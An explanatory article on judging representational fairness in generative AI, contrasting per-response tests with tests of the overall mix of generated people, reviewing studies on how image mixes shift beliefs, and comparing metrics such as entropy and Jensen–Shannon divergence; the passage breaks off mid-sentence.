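# Judging representational fairness in generative AI by single responses or by the whole population of responses

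## What does it mean to judge one response, or all of them?

Generative AI systems produce text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. Many prompts call for a person without giving that person's gender, race or age, and the system fills in those details. Representational fairness is fairness in how, and how often, social groups appear in the results. Researchers and companies test for it by judging whether a single response is acceptable or by looking at the mix of people across many responses. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

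The subject grew out of a distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly denies a group's members opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or housing. Representational harm affects a group's standing in society through what people come to believe about its members. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) credit this distinction to Solon Barocas and others (2017) and apply it to software that labels photographs. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) sort the representational harms of language systems into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, which is the failure to recognise that a group exists or differs from others.

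Fairness tests for lending or hiring carry over poorly to generated people. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Should Be Generated?* that such tests start from decisions about real people, but an invented character has not applied for a loan or a job. Some technical work also uses "representational fairness" more narrowly. In *RepFair-GAN* (2022), which concerns an older type of image generator, it means that every group appears about equally often. The broader sense does not require equal shares.

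### Why one prompt gives many people

An open prompt, such as "a picture of a firefighter", calls for a person or character without stating or implying which group they belong to. OpenAI used "firefighter" as its example in 2022, when it changed its image generator DALL·E 2 to reflect the world's diversity more accurately where a prompt gave no race or gender. A prompt that only implies the group is not open either. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) treats "the founding fathers" as a prompt for which the historical record already determines who appears.

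Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, explain that any prompt of reasonable length omits most of what a picture must contain, and that English grammar lets a writer mention a boss or a firefighter without giving a gender. Pictures allow less vagueness. An image generator has to produce a particular face unless it draws a stick figure or shows the firefighter from behind. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, add that a prompt rarely has one definitive correct response, so responses can't be scored for accuracy, the usual measure for classification software.

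The face changes from run to run because the system draws its response at random. A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. A number called the random seed fixes the starting noise. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) ran more than 22,000 prompts through two models with 1,024 seeds each. In a smaller test that switched seeds partway through a run, the starting noise largely controlled the content of the picture, and later noise made no visible difference. *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023) writes the seed as a second input beside the prompt, and each seed gives a different picture for the same prompt. Language models vary their responses by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, at random according to its probability.

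Every prompt, then, has an output distribution, which is the system's probability of giving each possible response. A user who types the firefighter prompt once sees one draw from that distribution, while a user who types it a thousand times sees a mix. The mix is the share of each group among the people depicted, perhaps 93% men and 7% women.

Whether 93 to 7 is a fair mix depends on what it is compared with. A comparator is any mix used for comparison, whether or not anyone has argued that responses ought to match it. A target mix is the mix that an evaluator says responses ought to have. For example, OpenAI scored its 2025 image generator on a scale where 1 stands for equal shares, which makes equal shares the comparator. But OpenAI did not call equal shares a target, and added that the data do not imply a single "correct" balance.

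### Four units of judgement

The smallest thing anyone can judge is one response: one picture of one firefighter.

A response can also show several people, so a single image can contain a mix. "A picture of a fire crew" might return six faces. In OpenAI's tests of that generator, prompts for individuals gave 79% men and 21% women, while prompts for groups gave 56% men and 44% women. Products that return several pictures at once can also show a mix in one response. Hutchinson and colleagues propose diverse sets of this kind under the slogan "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", so that a request for "a boss" would return many different people. Variety within each response is a stronger condition than variety overall. If every crew has three women and three men, the total is even, but it is also even if half the crews are all women and half are all men.

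Fairness can also be judged over one user's series of responses. *Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (2026) gives a toy case in which a user repeats the prompt "Give me a picture of an engineer" to a model that produces three men for every woman. After twelve pictures there are nine men and three women, and the problem is how many pictures to remove to restore the intended split, which would be six of the men for an even split. A user-level audit checks the responses that one user, or one kind of user, receives. Its results depend partly on whether the system keeps track of what it has already produced. A stateless deployment answers each request without any record of its other responses, so a user's first nine pictures of firefighters have no effect on the tenth.

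The largest unit is everything the system produces, for all its users. The system includes more than the model. Many products also rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the model (prompt revision), and many refuse some requests. Suppose a model gives 93% men for the firefighter prompt, and the product silently inserts "female" into half of all such prompts. If the model always produces a woman when the word is inserted, the share of men falls to 46.5%, even though the model is unchanged. A system-level audit therefore checks everything a deployed product produces, including its hidden prompt changes and its refusals. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, treat refusals as fairness outcomes because refusals determine who can obtain content for the same request. They criticise audits that discard refusals as missing data.

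### The two criteria

Here, *x* is the prompt, *y* is a response, and P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the system returns *y* given *x*.

A per-response criterion is a function *f*(*x*, *y*) that returns pass or fail given only a prompt *x* and one response *y*. The prompt matters as well as the response. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that a portrait of a Black woman is inoffensive, and so are the words "an angry person", but the portrait may reproduce a racist stereotype if it is the response to those words.

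A population criterion is a function *F* of the whole distribution P(*y* | *x*), so no single response can pass or fail it. It usually depends on each group's share of the responses. For pictures of one person, a group's share is the sum of P(*y* | *x*) over all responses *y* that depict a member of that group. The system passes if these shares are close enough to the target shares.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, express both criteria as requirements on an average. Let φ(*y*) equal 1 if a text has a certain feature and 0 if it lacks it. They call a requirement "pointwise" if φ must average 1.0, because then every text must have the feature (in their example, being about sports). They call it "distributional" if φ must average, say, 0.5, so that half of the texts mention a female character but no particular text has to.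 Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, similarly distinguish "instance harm" from "distributional harm".

A criterion that counts over many responses is not necessarily a population criterion, because each response may still be judged separately. Hao and colleagues compute a "safe rate", which is 1 minus the share of generated images that are harmful. Each harmful image is a fault in itself, even if the calculation covers thousands of images. By contrast, in a set of images that is 93% male, no single picture of a man is a fault. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about invented characters in text. These characters have no true identity for the model to get wrong, so "no single generation is an error", but the consistent absence of a group can still matter.

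One sample is also very weak evidence about the distribution it came from. Suppose one image generator draws only men as firefighters and another draws men half the time. A single picture of a male firefighter could easily have come from either. Ten men in a row would be strong evidence against the second generator, which would produce that result with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. But a generator that draws men 90% of the time would produce ten in a row about 35% of the time, so ten pictures could hardly distinguish it from the one that draws only men.

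### Passing one and failing the other

Suppose, for illustration, that the target mix is half women and half men, and that the per-response criterion fails any picture that demeans the person in it. A large batch of firefighter pictures can then meet both standards, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| | The mix matches the target | The mix misses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Every picture passes | About half the firefighters are women, and every picture shows a capable person at work. | Every picture shows a capable person at work, and all of them are men. |
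| At least one picture fails | About half the firefighters are women, but one of the women appears undressed in a pin-up pose. | Nearly all the firefighters are men, and one of the few women appears undressed in a pin-up pose. |

The all-male batch in the top right is the standard example. Rauh and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "he was a doctor", which harms nobody, although a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender may do harm in aggregate. The bottom left gets less attention, but experiments have come close to it. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used prompts that specified which group should appear, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". They then adjusted the images to score higher on PickScore, a program that predicts which images people will prefer. The rate of sexualised or otherwise unsafe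 images rose by 19% on average for female subjects and by 7% for male ones. Counting the women and men in the prompts would not have revealed this. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), distinguishes "representation bias", meaning skewed shares, from "stereotyping bias", in which groups appear in unprompted roles, traits or settings.

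These two criteria are independent, but not every pair of criteria is. For example, if a rule failed every picture of a male firefighter as a stereotype, a batch in which every picture passed would show only women and would miss the target by as much as the all-male batch.

### What the choice decides

A developer who adopts a per-response criterion will train for high scores on single responses, which can distort the overall mix of responses. Image developers often use reward models, programs that take one image and one prompt and return a number for quality or fit. Suppose such a program scores male firefighters slightly higher than female ones. An image generator would then get the highest total by drawing men every time, because nothing in the score rewards variety. Abdel Magid and colleagues observed a similar shift with prompts that didn't specify race. Among images that had shown Black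 subjects before optimisation, a classifier labelled more than 80% as showing White subjects after optimisation with either of two widely used reward models, ImageReward and HPS.

Training a model to meet a population criterion requires a different objective. Khalifa and colleagues argue that rewards on individual outputs cannot enforce a condition on the whole set. They instead specify the desired averages, then look for the distribution that meets them while departing least from the original model. The solution is simple for one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a story has a female lead. If 7% of a model's firefighter stories have one and the target is 50%, each of those stories becomes about 7.1 times as likely and each of the others about 0.54 times as likely. Stories within each group keep their relative odds, so a demeaning story about a woman becomes more likely by the same factor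 as a respectful one.

Auditors face a similar choice. An auditor looking for bad single responses wants a wide range of prompts, including hostile ones, and can learn something from one response to each. An auditor estimating a mix has to send the same prompt many times, as OpenAI did in 2025 with 20 resamplings per prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, takes the first approach. Its safety evaluation gives the share of adversarial prompts that led to a prohibited image reaching the user (1.09% for one model and 1.41% for the other), and the card contains no test of the mix. Academic benchmarks for language models have tended toward the second approach. Only four of the 17 that Rauh and colleagues classified in 2022 looked for harm in single outputs.

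Even when an auditor samples many responses, the results depend on the choice of prompts, because P(*y* | *x*) is a different distribution for each prompt *x*. Vladimirova and colleagues tested one language model on four demographic groups (Christian and Muslim men and women) and counted stereotyped keywords. Each group's worst rate exceeded a 5% alarm threshold when the prompts asked for a story continuation, but none did when they asked for a human-resources memo.

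Whether one person can document a complaint depends on whether it concerns a single response or all of them. A user who receives the pin-up firefighter can submit the prompt and the picture as a complete case, but one who receives an ordinary male firefighter has nothing to submit, even if the system has never drawn a woman. The person with the grievance need not be a user at all, since Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harms damage the standing of a whole group and not specific individuals. Evidence about the mix of responses has to come from someone who can sample the system many times, or from the company that holds the records.

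## Can a single response be unfair, or only a pattern?

A single response can portray someone unfairly, but it is much harder to show that its choice of whom to portray is unfair. Most of the argument for judging many responses together starts from that difficulty.

### What one response can show

Demeaning portrayal is the clearest case of unfairness in a single response. Corvi and colleagues define stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as things a system does with words, following the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts. Austin separated the wording of an utterance from its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question, serves as a request, and may lead someone to pass the salt. On this account, a demeaning act disempowers a group, or a person as a member of that group, by presenting them as different from others. A reader can see what is wrong with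 Corvi and colleagues' example, "Obviously bisexuals are messed up", without seeing another response.

Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and it treats the shared trait as the mark of a genuine member. For example, "Gay men are not very masculine" implies that a masculine gay man is less authentically gay. Corvi and colleagues also count favourable generalisations as stereotyping, such as praise for a "model minority".

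These definitions fit sentences better than pictures. The sentence "all firefighters are men" states a generalisation, which a picture of one male firefighter does not. Corvi and colleagues limit their framework to language. A single picture can still stereotype in combination with its prompt, as the "angry person" portrait does. The depicted person's group is seldom enough by itself to make a picture a stereotype. A rule that failed every picture of a female nurse would forbid depicting most nurses, so a workable per-response test has to take account of pose, clothing, role and setting.

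Only some erasure is visible in a single response. The statement "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" denies that a group exists, and a reader can object to it immediately. A short story with no bisexual characters makes no such claim, and any short story leaves out most groups. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that erasure is especially hard to identify because it often consists of a lack of representation. Their framework records whether particular behaviours occur, and they leave the study of distributions to later work.

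A response can also contradict its prompt. If a user asks for a picture of a female firefighter and gets a man, the prompt and the picture are enough to show the fault, regardless of the system's other responses. Errors about historical figures are the same kind of fault but are harder to judge.

A single response has its own demographic mix if it shows or lists several people. Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, measured that mix in responses from Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google language model. They prompted it for the names of people in 105 professions. When asked for a few CEOs to follow, for example, it listed Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Steve Jobs. They scored each list by its entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the people listed. A list of one gender scores 0 bits, and a list split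 evenly between women and men scores 1. The model's lists averaged 0.02 bits for gender and 0.04 for ethnicity.

Those averages make the lists look slightly more uniform than they were. Only 26% of the responses named anyone, and Lahoti and colleagues scored all the others as 0. Dividing by 0.26 gives about 0.08 for gender among the responses that named people, which is still close to one gender per list. Adding an instruction to be diverse hardly helped (0.03). Lahoti and colleagues increased diversity much more by having the model write several critiques of its own list, write several new drafts, and vote for the best one. With worked examples in the prompt, this method raised the averages to 0.49 for gender and 1.08 for ethnicity.

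A short list is weak evidence, however. Suppose a system picks three CEOs at random from a large pool that is half women. A quarter of its lists will contain only one gender, and a test that fails such lists would fail them even though the system is even-handed. With ten names, the share drops to about 0.2%. Checking for a lopsided cast therefore works for long lists and crowd scenes but is unreliable for groups of three.

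### Comparisons that need a second response

Some unfair treatment is visible only when two responses are compared. A counterfactual test changes the group named in a prompt, keeps the rest of the wording, and compares the results. Hao and colleagues give the example of "male CEO" and "female CEO", whose images should not differ much in sexual explicitness. Or suppose that the man sits behind a desk in a corner office and the woman stands in a corridor holding a folder. Either picture would be acceptable on its own, and the complaint is about the difference between them.

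Showing unfairness takes at least two responses, and usually more. Hao and colleagues write the fairness condition as *r*(*x*) − *r*(*x*′) ≤ *e*, where *x* and *x*′ are the paired prompts, *r* is the rate of harmful responses and *e* is the largest gap the evaluator will accept. Estimating a rate takes many responses. Suppose a generator sexualises 2% of its male CEOs and 10% of its female CEOs. If an auditor draws one picture of each, there is an 88% chance that the pair will show no difference and a 2% chance that only the male CEO will be sexualised, which would suggest the opposite bias. Starting both pictures from the same random seed may reduce the effect of chance, but one pair is still too few to estimate a rate.

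Counterfactual tests name a group in every prompt, so they also can't show how a generator responds when no group is named. A generator could treat "male CEO" and "female CEO" identically and still draw only men when the prompt is "CEO".

### Why no single choice of person is an error

Zheng and colleagues argue for judging the whole population of responses because an invented character has no true identity to get wrong. But a single response that lists real people can be wrong. For example, recommending Steve Jobs as a CEO to follow is a mistake because he died in 2011.

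Once a system has invented many firefighters, we can also assess which kinds of people appear in the role and which never do. Zheng and colleagues call what the system distributes here "representational possibility", the possibility of appearing in a given role in the world that the prompt describes. This is separate from access to the real job. A group that never appears in the role has no share of this possibility.

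Concern about absence is much older than generative AI. Zheng and colleagues cite the sociologist Gaye Tuchman, whose 1978 work on women in the mass media popularised the term "symbolic annihilation" for the way a medium can omit or trivialise a group. In television too, viewers could reasonably object to a whole schedule in which no drama had a woman in the lead, even though no single drama had to have one.

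The argument shows only that the choice of group cannot be inaccurate, and a response can have other faults. For example, a generated firefighter in a pin-up pose has no true identity to misrepresent, but the picture still demeans her. Zheng and colleagues limit their claim to who appears, not how they are portrayed. They also treat which mix of groups would be fair as a separate question, whose answer needs its own justification.

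A set of pictures can be unfair even if no single picture in it is, because any unfairness lies in how likely the generator is to draw each kind of person. A generator that draws men half the time and one that always draws men are not equally fair, even though a single picture of a man is equally unobjectionable from either.

A developer who trains and releases an image generator also sets the odds for all of its responses at once, so one party is responsible for them and can be judged on that decision. In some other collective problems, no single party is responsible. When thousands of drivers pollute a city, each can truthfully say that one car fewer would make no measurable difference.

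People who object to a group's absence may think it bad in itself or bad because of its effects. If it is bad in itself, a world of pictures without female firefighters slights women even if no viewer's opinion changes. Corvi and colleagues similarly hold that an output that reproduces a harmful social hierarchy entrenches it at the moment of generation, and that changes in people's beliefs are a further effect that may come later. But if the harm is complete at that moment, no study of viewers could count against their claim. Jennifer Chien and David Danks, whose 2024 taxonomy Corvi and colleagues discuss, instead hold that representational harm consists of effects on people's thoughts and feelings, which experiments can look for.

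### Do patterns change what people believe?

Much of the evidence comes from image search, where the question of who appears in the results came up years before it did for image generators. Researchers borrowed from cultivation theory, which holds that the people and roles viewers see on television shape their beliefs about the real world.

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked people in the United States what percentage of workers in various jobs were women. They hid this question among others about education, growth and prestige. Two weeks later, the same people saw an artificial page of image results for each job, with a gender split that the researchers had chosen, and then estimated the percentage again. Kay and colleagues summarised the second estimates with this equation, in which all quantities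 are shares between 0 and 1:

later estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the results

The researchers describe this as a shift of about 7%, meaning seven percentage points between seeing a page of only men and a page of only women. A person who first estimated 30% would be expected to say 31.5% after the page of men and 38.5% after the page of women. This is the largest expected effect, and a change from 10% women to 50% would move the estimate by only 2.8 points. The effect was statistically reliable but small, and the researchers measured it immediately after the viewing. The participants also knew a good deal beforehand, as their first estimates tracked official employment figures closely, with an R² of 0.72.

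Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, removed that prior knowledge by choosing four trades that few Americans could describe: chandler, draper, peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary. Each of their 130 participants saw some trades with nine men for every woman and others with equal numbers of men and women. The ratios came from Google image results for "person", which were about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey and about 50% in Iceland and Finland.

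Before seeing any pictures, participants tended to assume that a member of each trade was a man. Afterwards, they thought a woman was the likelier member 58% of the time for the evenly split trades and 31% of the time for the male-dominated ones. They were then also more likely to pick a female applicant over a male one for the evenly split trades than for the male-dominated ones. In a statistical analysis, the change in participants' idea of a typical worker accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in hiring choices.

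The male-dominated sets did not significantly change what these participants already assumed. The effect came from the even sets, which removed that assumption. A second experiment, with 137 people, compared sets that were 90% men with sets that were 70% women, and each kind moved judgements towards the gender in the majority. A third, with 128 people, found the same for hiring choices.

These effects look far larger than those in Kay and colleagues' study, although the two studies measured outcomes on different scales. The effects are most likely larger because people who know nothing about perukers have only the pictures to go on. The design may also have inflated the results, since each participant saw both kinds of set and could have guessed the study's purpose. That might explain why an even set led people to favour women slightly instead of leaving them neutral.

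Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, recruited a nationally representative US sample of 450 people, of whom 423 finished the study. Each participant looked up 22 occupations on either Google Images or Google News and uploaded one picture or written description for each, except for a control group that searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

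The ratings of people who had searched for images were on average 0.06 further from neutral, in either direction, than those of either other group. Text searches made no detectable difference compared with the control. The effect of image searches was much larger for some occupations. For example, the mean rating for "model" was −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches. The image group also showed a stronger automatic association of men with science and women with the liberal arts than the control group did, both immediately and three days later. Guilbeault and colleagues call the association result suggestive, because psychologists dispute the reliability of the test.

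This experiment is weaker support for the population argument than it first appears. It compared pictures with text and did not vary the mix of pictures between groups. Each participant also scanned a page of results and then selected one item, so the effect could have come from the whole page or from the one picture they chose.

Three later experiments used generative AI or a simulation of it, and none compared one mix of groups with another. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), 100 people repeatedly chose which of six headshots was most likely to show a financial manager. Half then viewed pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, about 85% of which showed White men, and the other half viewed fractals. Seeing the generated managers changed people's judgements, but the experiment doesn't show what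 effect an even mix of managers would have had, because the only alternative was fractals.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) describes an experiment on portrayal in which participants picked character traits to match strangers' faces, first alone and then with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The researchers controlled whether the suggested traits reinforced, neutralised or challenged gender stereotypes, and found that suggestions could amplify or reverse people's bias.

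*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) had participants evaluate job candidates whose profiles carried a real photograph, a retouched one or an AI-generated face. The generated faces averaged 5.75 on a seven-point scale of attractiveness, against 2.99 for the real ones. Profiles with generated faces had no significant advantage, with 84.8% advancing to interview compared with 82.5% of those with real photographs. But participants who had seen generated faces gave lower evaluations to the real candidates who came next. Retouched photographs had no such effect. Because attractiveness is not membership of a social group, the result is not evidence about groups' shares of generated pictures, but it does show that pictures nobody would complain about can make viewers judge other people more harshly.

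The evidence therefore supports a modest form of the premise that patterns change beliefs. Pictures of familiar jobs change beliefs a little, and pictures of unfamiliar ones seem to change them a lot. If that holds for generated images, the mix of images a generator produces will matter most for the jobs, places and communities its users know least about. It is still unclear how long these changes last, because the longest follow-up in the search experiments was three days, whereas cultivation theory concerns years of viewing.

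### The case for judging each response

No user sees the whole population of responses. If an image generator draws firefighters as women 10% of the time, a user who asks for five pictures of firefighters has a 59% chance of seeing no women. Even if it draws women half the time, about 6% of such users will see only one gender. If fairness is about how a product treats each user, an average over other people's requests seems irrelevant.

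The strength of this objection depends on how beliefs respond to pictures. In Kay and colleagues' equation, each additional percentage point of women in the results has the same small effect. Users' average estimate is therefore 3.5 points higher than if everyone had seen only men, whether everyone sees an even set or half see only men and half see only women. The overall mix can thus affect public opinion although nobody sees it. But the equation assumes equal effects rather than testing for them, and that assumption may be wrong. If the first woman in a set changes a viewer's beliefs much more than the fifth does, the way women are spread across users matters a great deal, and the natural thing to judge is each user's own series.

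People also share the pictures they generate. A generated picture of a firefighter on a school poster reaches hundreds of children who never typed a prompt, and the pictures those children see over a year depend on the requests of many users.

Another objection is that a pattern has no identifiable victim. If fairness is owed to particular people, it is unclear who is wronged when an image generator never draws a female firefighter.

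People recognize harms without identifiable victims in other fields. A factory's emissions may raise the number of cancers in a town even though no patient can prove that the factory caused theirs. The hiring results suggest something similar. If an employer's idea of a peruker came from a page of men, a woman who lost the job would not know why, and the employer might not know either. These examples answer the claim that no one is harmed, but a harm spread this thinly still gives no one person a strong claim to redress. Duties on developers would therefore address it better than individual complaints. There is also no agreed way to weigh a serious insult to one user against a shift of two or three percentage points in what millions believe.

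Steering a system towards chosen shares can also make individual responses worse. A developer who wants women to be half of all depicted firefighters could reach that share with token women who stand at the edge of the crew or pose for the camera while the men fight the fire. Kay and colleagues found a related problem in image search results, where people of the gender that was rarer in a job tended to look less professional and more inappropriate. They call this "the sexy construction worker problem". Showing more pictures of that kind would increase the number of women but worsen their portrayal. Kay and colleagues therefore suggest pairing equal shares with corrections to how the added people appear.

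Steering a model toward diverse responses can also override what the user asked for. Lahoti and colleagues tested this with prompts that named a group, such as female musicians, where including other genders would be a mistake. The model did worst at following the request when the prompt included five examples of diverse responses. It did much better with their critique-and-vote method, which still varied the musicians' ethnicity.

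Tokenism and disregard for the prompt are good reasons not to use shares as the only measure of success, but they don't justify ignoring shares altogether. Both faults can be visible in a single response, so a developer can test for them while adjusting the mix.

Choosing every picture on its own merits also has a drawback. In another of Kay and colleagues' studies, participants selected the best image to represent a job, and they were more likely to select a person of the gender that dominates the job, even after the researchers accounted for how professional or attractive each picture looked. Each choice was reasonable for someone who wanted a recognisable picture, but a search engine or image generator that always followed such choices would show almost no male nurses.

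The last objection is that a set of responses with plenty of women can still follow stereotypes. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten language models write story openings about a main character in each of 106 occupations. Each model wrote 75 openings per occupation, each in a fresh conversation so that no story could influence the next. A program inferred each character's gender from the name and was right for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories the researchers checked by hand. Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only five.

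By contrast, 82% of the older model GPT-2 XL's protagonists were men. Chen and colleagues suspect that the change came from later training methods, in which developers tune a model on example responses and people's ratings. That is plausible, but the older and newer models differ in many other ways.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most male to most female. They compared each model's ranking with US employment statistics and with a survey of how male or female people consider each job. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is the proportion of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 with the survey and 0.54 with the statistics. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.57 means that the two rankings agree on about 78% of pairs. All ten models agreed more with the survey than with the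 statistics, by margins from 0.03 for GPT-4o to 0.12 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are differences of degree, since people's ideas about who does which job are fairly accurate. The models had added women in nearly every occupation but kept much of the familiar order of jobs.

This finding is a problem for judging fairness by the total number of women. It does not favour judging single responses either, because no single story could have revealed the ranking. Chen and colleagues needed 7,950 stories from each model to see it. A separate target for each occupation would have exposed the problem, and if women were half of the characters in every occupation, there would be no ranking.

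Counting characters would not show how they are portrayed. *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI* (2026) cites research on generated pictures of journalists that examined how the journalists look as well as who they are. In text, half the surgeons in a set of stories could be women while the men perform the operations and the women doubt their abilities. One story about a hesitant surgeon is unremarkable, so an auditor would have to read many stories and count again to find out whether the hesitant surgeons are nearly always women.

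## How is the mix of many responses measured?

To measure a mix, an auditor chooses prompts, sends each one many times, labels the people in the responses, works out each group's share and checks the shares against a comparator. Choices and errors at each step can change the result.

### From prompts to shares

Yamani and Baslyman (2024) describe an evaluation procedure for image generators in which the evaluator first chooses the prompts, the attribute to study, its possible values and the thresholds for a verdict. The wording of the prompts can greatly affect the result. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) gave the image generator Stable Diffusion four prompts that began "A photo with the face of" and ended with different neutral words. Women made up 18.6% of the faces for "an individual", 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being"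 and 54.8% for "a person". An audit that used only one of these prompts could report a heavy male skew or a slight female one, depending on which one it used.

People or software can label the pictures, and the label records only how the person looks to the labeller. Teo and colleagues paid crowd workers to label about 9,000 faces from each of two face generators. For skin tone, *DebiasPI* (2025) uses a program that finds the pixels of the main face, averages their colour and matches the result to a shade on the Monk scale, a standard set of skin tones. This is quick and repeatable, but a face in shadow will be measured as darker than the same face in sunlight.

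A labeller can't categorise some people, such as a firefighter behind a mask. For text, Zheng and colleagues therefore report both the mapped-output rate, which is the share of responses that the labeller could place in a category, and each group's share of those responses. If 100 pictures show 60 men, 20 women and 20 masked figures, the mapped-output rate is 80% and the share of men is 75%.

### Measuring the distance between two mixes

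Let *p* be a group's share of the responses and *q* its share in the comparator. The most direct measure is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|, summed over all groups. It is the fraction of responses that would have to show someone from a different group for the two mixes to match. If a generator draws 93% men and 7% women, its distance from equal shares is 0.43.

The L2 fairness discrepancy squares the gaps, adds them up and takes the square root: √Σ(*p* − *q*)². *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019) defined it using a classifier's probabilities instead of firm labels. If the classifier gives a 60% probability that a face is a woman's, the face adds 0.6 to the count of women and 0.4 to the count of men.

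Lahoti and colleagues used Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, to score lists of names. It is calculated from the groups' shares *p* alone, without a reference distribution *q*. Dividing it by its largest possible value, log₂ of the number of groups, gives the scale that OpenAI used in 2025, where 1 means equal shares. Entropy does not depend on which group is in the majority, so 93% men and 93% women both score 0.37. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), which audits pictures of objects, reverses the scale by subtracting the scaled entropy from 1, so a higher score means less variety.

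The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), allows any comparator but behaves badly when a group is missing. If *q* is 0 for a group that appears in the responses, the result is infinite. With *p* and *q* swapped, it is infinite when the generator never draws a group that the comparator includes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each mix with their midpoint, *m* = ½(*p* + *q*):

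JS = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the mixes are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no group in common. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) gives the upper limit as log 2, which is about 0.69 in natural logarithms, so scores from two studies are comparable only if they use the same kind of logarithm. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of generated faces, shows the measure's practical advantage over Kullback–Leibler. For one generator's mix of ages, the Kullback–Leibler figure was 0.86 (95% interval 0.70 to 4.44), while the Jensen–Shannon figure was 0.12 (0.11 to 0.13). The Kullback–Leibler interval is probably so wide because one age group was rare enough to almost disappear from some of the repeated calculations used to estimate it.

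The table scores four mixes against equal shares.

| Men–women | Total variation | L2 discrepancy | Scaled entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 93–7 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 7–93 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 100–0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.31 |

On a Jensen–Shannon scale from 0 to 1, a generator that produces only men scores just 0.31 against an equal split of men and women, because half of the comparison group is also men. A generator that produces only one race scores 0.69 against seven equal racial groups. Both generators have the least possible variety, so a higher score for race than for gender may only reflect the larger number of categories.

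These measures also treat all groups as equally different from one another, which doesn't suit ages and skin tones. If the comparator is entirely shade 5 on a ten-shade scale, a generator that draws only shade 6 and one that draws only shade 10 both get the worst possible Jensen–Shannon score. *DebiasPI* therefore also uses the earth mover's distance, which multiplies each share that must move to match the comparator by the distance it moves. If adjacent shades are one unit apart, the two generators score 1 and 5.

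### Why pooling prompts hides stereotypes

Suppose Model A draws women half the time for both "doctor" and "nurse", while Model B draws only male doctors and only female nurses. If an auditor collects 100 pictures per prompt from each model and pools each model's pictures across the two prompts, both models show 100 women and 100 men, which gives an entropy of 1. If the auditor scores each prompt separately, the entropy is 1 for both of Model A's prompts and 0 for both of Model B's. Pooling hides the difference between a model that always follows the stereotype and one that ignores it.

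When each prompt supplies the same number of responses, the entropy of the pooled responses is at least as high as the average entropy of the separate prompts, so pooling never understates the average variety within prompts. For a related reason, OpenAI reports more than overall shares, which it says are hard to interpret across a wide set of prompts. Its 2025 pictures of individuals were 79% men overall. A single prompt with that mix would have an entropy of 0.74, but the reported entropy was 0.27, which suggests that many prompts gave a far more lopsided mix than the total.

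Averaging the scores of separate prompts is better than pooling, but it can still hide a stereotype. Suppose Model C draws 70% men for "doctor" and 70% women for "nurse", while Model D draws 70% women for both. All four mixes have an entropy of 0.88, although only Model C follows the stereotype. An auditor can avoid this by publishing each group's share for each prompt next to the summary score.

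### Groups that overlap

Testing each attribute separately can also miss gaps in how attributes combine. A generator that draws equal numbers of White women and Black men, and no one else, would pass a test for gender and a test for race despite never drawing a Black woman.

Multi-group proportional representation looks for the worst gap over a whole collection of groups, which may overlap. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, adapted it from work on search results and define it as

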